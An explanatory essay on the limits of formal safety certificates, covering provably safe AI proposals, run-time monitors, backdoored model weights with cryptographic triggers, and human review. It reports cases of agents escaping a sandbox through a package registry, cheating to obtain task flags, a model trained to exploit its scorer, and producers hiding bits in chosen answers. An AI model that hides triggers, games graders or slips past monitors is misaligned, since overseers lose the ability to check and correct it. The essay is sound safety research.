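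There are no comparably reliable equations for what a drug molecule does in the body. A checker can confirm that every atom has a permitted number of bonds and that the molecule isn't on a list of banned substances. It may also confirm that a program computed the predicted binding strength correctly, but that prediction relies on approximations because exact quantum calculations for a large molecule would take far too long. None of these checks shows that the drug works in a living body or does no harm.

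A checker can compare a medical recommendation with a guideline. If the guideline allows 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 milligrams, a patient who weighs 60 kilograms should get at most 900 milligrams. The checker can also look for the drug in the patient's recorded allergies. But it can't determine whether the record is complete, the diagnosis is right or the drug will help this patient. Two patients with the same illness may also disagree about whether a small chance of a longer life is worth severe side effects.

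### Forecasts

A checker can confirm that a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, that they follow from stated data and a stated model, and that the forecaster committed to them before the event. It can't confirm that a 70% chance of rain was correct, since it could also have rained if the chance was 30%. Kang and Kim argue that no checker can settle such a claim from mathematics alone, because the world determines the true probability.

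A long record is better evidence. If it rained on about 70 of every 100 days for which the forecaster said 70%, those forecasts were well calibrated. But in a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is also well calibrated, and isn't much use.

### Model weights with no hidden behaviour

A developer might claim that a model's weights contain no hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer. A checker can confirm that the file is the one the developer announced, or that the model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. The full claim is harder to certify because people may disagree about which behaviour counts as hidden, any harm depends on the circumstances in which the model acts, and the claim covers every future conversation.

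Even a precisely stated property, such as "no prompt makes the model print this password", would take too long to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token prompts.

A dishonest producer can make the search harder still. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to give a model a secret trigger that works only if part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. Testers who can't forge the signature have practically no chance of finding such an input, however many they try. Inspecting the model's weights would expose the simplest version, but for some simple kinds of model the researchers hid the trigger even from people who can do that.

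### The case for proofs about the physical world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend proofs to physical and social systems despite these obstacles. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible, and that people can easily check its proofs even if they don't understand the AI. They would put the checkers in tamper-resistant hardware, so that a device acts only after confirming that the action meets a formal specification.

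In one scenario Tegmark and Omohundro describe, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the DNA synthesizer, the drones and the computer chips that run the AI would not run without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than a proof of safety is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They note that computers have finitely many states and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct in principle for a formally described finite machine, because a complete list of its reachable states would be a proof, however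 impractical. But the theorem applies only to the description, so a machine proved safe can still fail if a chip overheats.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says "provable" should mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. The description would then have to include everything physics allows an attacker to do. Tegmark and Omohundro list two parts of this as open problems: how to limit the error when a formal model represents a physical device, and how to prove that sensors detect every possible kind of tampering.

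### Whether the model covers reality

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, to rule out failures caused by internal bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

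*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a broader framework than Tegmark and Omohundro's, with a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, an engineer may not know what load a bridge will carry, but may know that the load never exceeds 40 kilonewtons. A proof that covers every load up to that limit also covers the actual one.

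Ammann is right that such a proof doesn't need complete data, but somebody still has to show that the limit holds, and no proof within the model can do this. Generous limits can also make the proof impossible. If the model lets any driver swerve at any moment, almost no moving car can be proved safe. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic, a model that allows everything other drivers might do would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

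Dickson also says that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. A certificate might then show that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, but this bound is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

The DNA synthesizer is the clearest test of these arguments. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

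Hatfield-Dodds writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs of this kind are far beyond current biology. Ammann's test also assumes that a sequence does harm by entering cells as a virus, but Dickson notes that someone could insert it directly with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board decide which sequences are safe and list them as permitted. The proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. This certificate is much more realistic, but it is narrower than the 2023 proposal, in which the software that designs molecules also had to prove its designs safe for humans.

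Dickson asks how users would know, even with a valid proof, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication but agrees that users also need to know that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Advocates have since concentrated on software. Ammann's reply excludes chatbots, the weights of large models and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She now directs a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, that originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through checkers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) considers timely international agreement on this less likely and puts cybersecurity first. For climate and economic models, she suggests that a checker may have to test consistency instead of correctness. In a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presents AI-written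 code with proofs as an alternative to deploying powerful neural networks directly.

Verified software can still protect physical machines. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can keep out hackers, though it doesn't show that the helicopter can't crash. Dickson also expects proofs about code to be worthwhile.

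Dickson and Ammann still disagree about how much AI will help with the models. Dickson argues that human experts have worked on such models for decades, so adding more workers of human ability may not be enough. Ammann answers that AI assistants could draft parts of a model and find counterexamples that reveal its mistakes. Recent progress in AI-written proofs doesn't settle this, because Dickson already accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems.

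### Narrower claims and run-time monitors

A narrower claim can be useful even if nobody can specify the AI component itself. Seshia and colleagues point out that it is hard to write a formal specification for recognizing pedestrians, but easy to require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object. A proof that the car meets this requirement relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and they suggest that the car monitor these assumptions as it drives.

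A monitor can also hand control to a simpler backup. Suppose an AI system fills a tank that must never hold more than 100 litres. At most 10 litres can flow in during each step, and the backup needs one step to close the valve. The monitor lets the AI system continue only while the level is at most 80:

1. If the level is at most 80, one more step raises it to at most 90.
2. If the level is now above 80, the backup takes over, and at most 10 more litres flow in before the valve closes.

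The tank therefore never holds more than 100 litres, whatever the AI system does. This is a real certificate, but it assumes that the gauge is accurate and that the inflow never exceeds 10 litres per step.

Commenting on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee is conditional, and a second monitor that measures the inflow can test one of its conditions. Unlike a proof, this monitor detects a false assumption only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late to close the valve.

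A monitor also can check only what passes through it. According to Kang and Kim, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandbox through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

A certificate also doesn't prevent the producer from choosing among valid answers for its own purposes. If about a million timetables meet the specification, choosing one can carry 20 bits of hidden information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The producer can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit.

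### Tests, statistics and human review

A physical test includes the details that a model leaves out. If engineers park loaded lorries on a new bridge, they test the real steel and ground, but only under that load and on that day, so they learn little about corrosion thirty years later. A clinical trial likewise measures a drug's average effect on the participants, but can't guarantee that the drug will help the next patient.

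Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a system fails. If a system failed in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. These bounds hold only if future cases resemble the random tests, and someone who knows a secret trigger can choose inputs that contain it. A certificate covers every case, including those an adversary picks.

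Human reviewers can judge things that no specification covers, such as whether a summary left out something important. But nobody else can rerun their judgement the way a checker reruns a proof, and reviewers can be fooled. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to judge models' answers under a time limit. Training the models on human approval made their answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 for programming tasks.

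Reviewers do better with more time and access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the objective for the teams to find. If an audit of another model finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the auditors may have missed something.

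Automated graders are cheaper than people, but they can reward the wrong thing. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents had to obtain a secret text, called a flag, to show they had completed their task. Kang and Kim cite OpenAI's finding that most agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. The flag was a valid certificate that an agent had the text, but not that it had done the task as intended.
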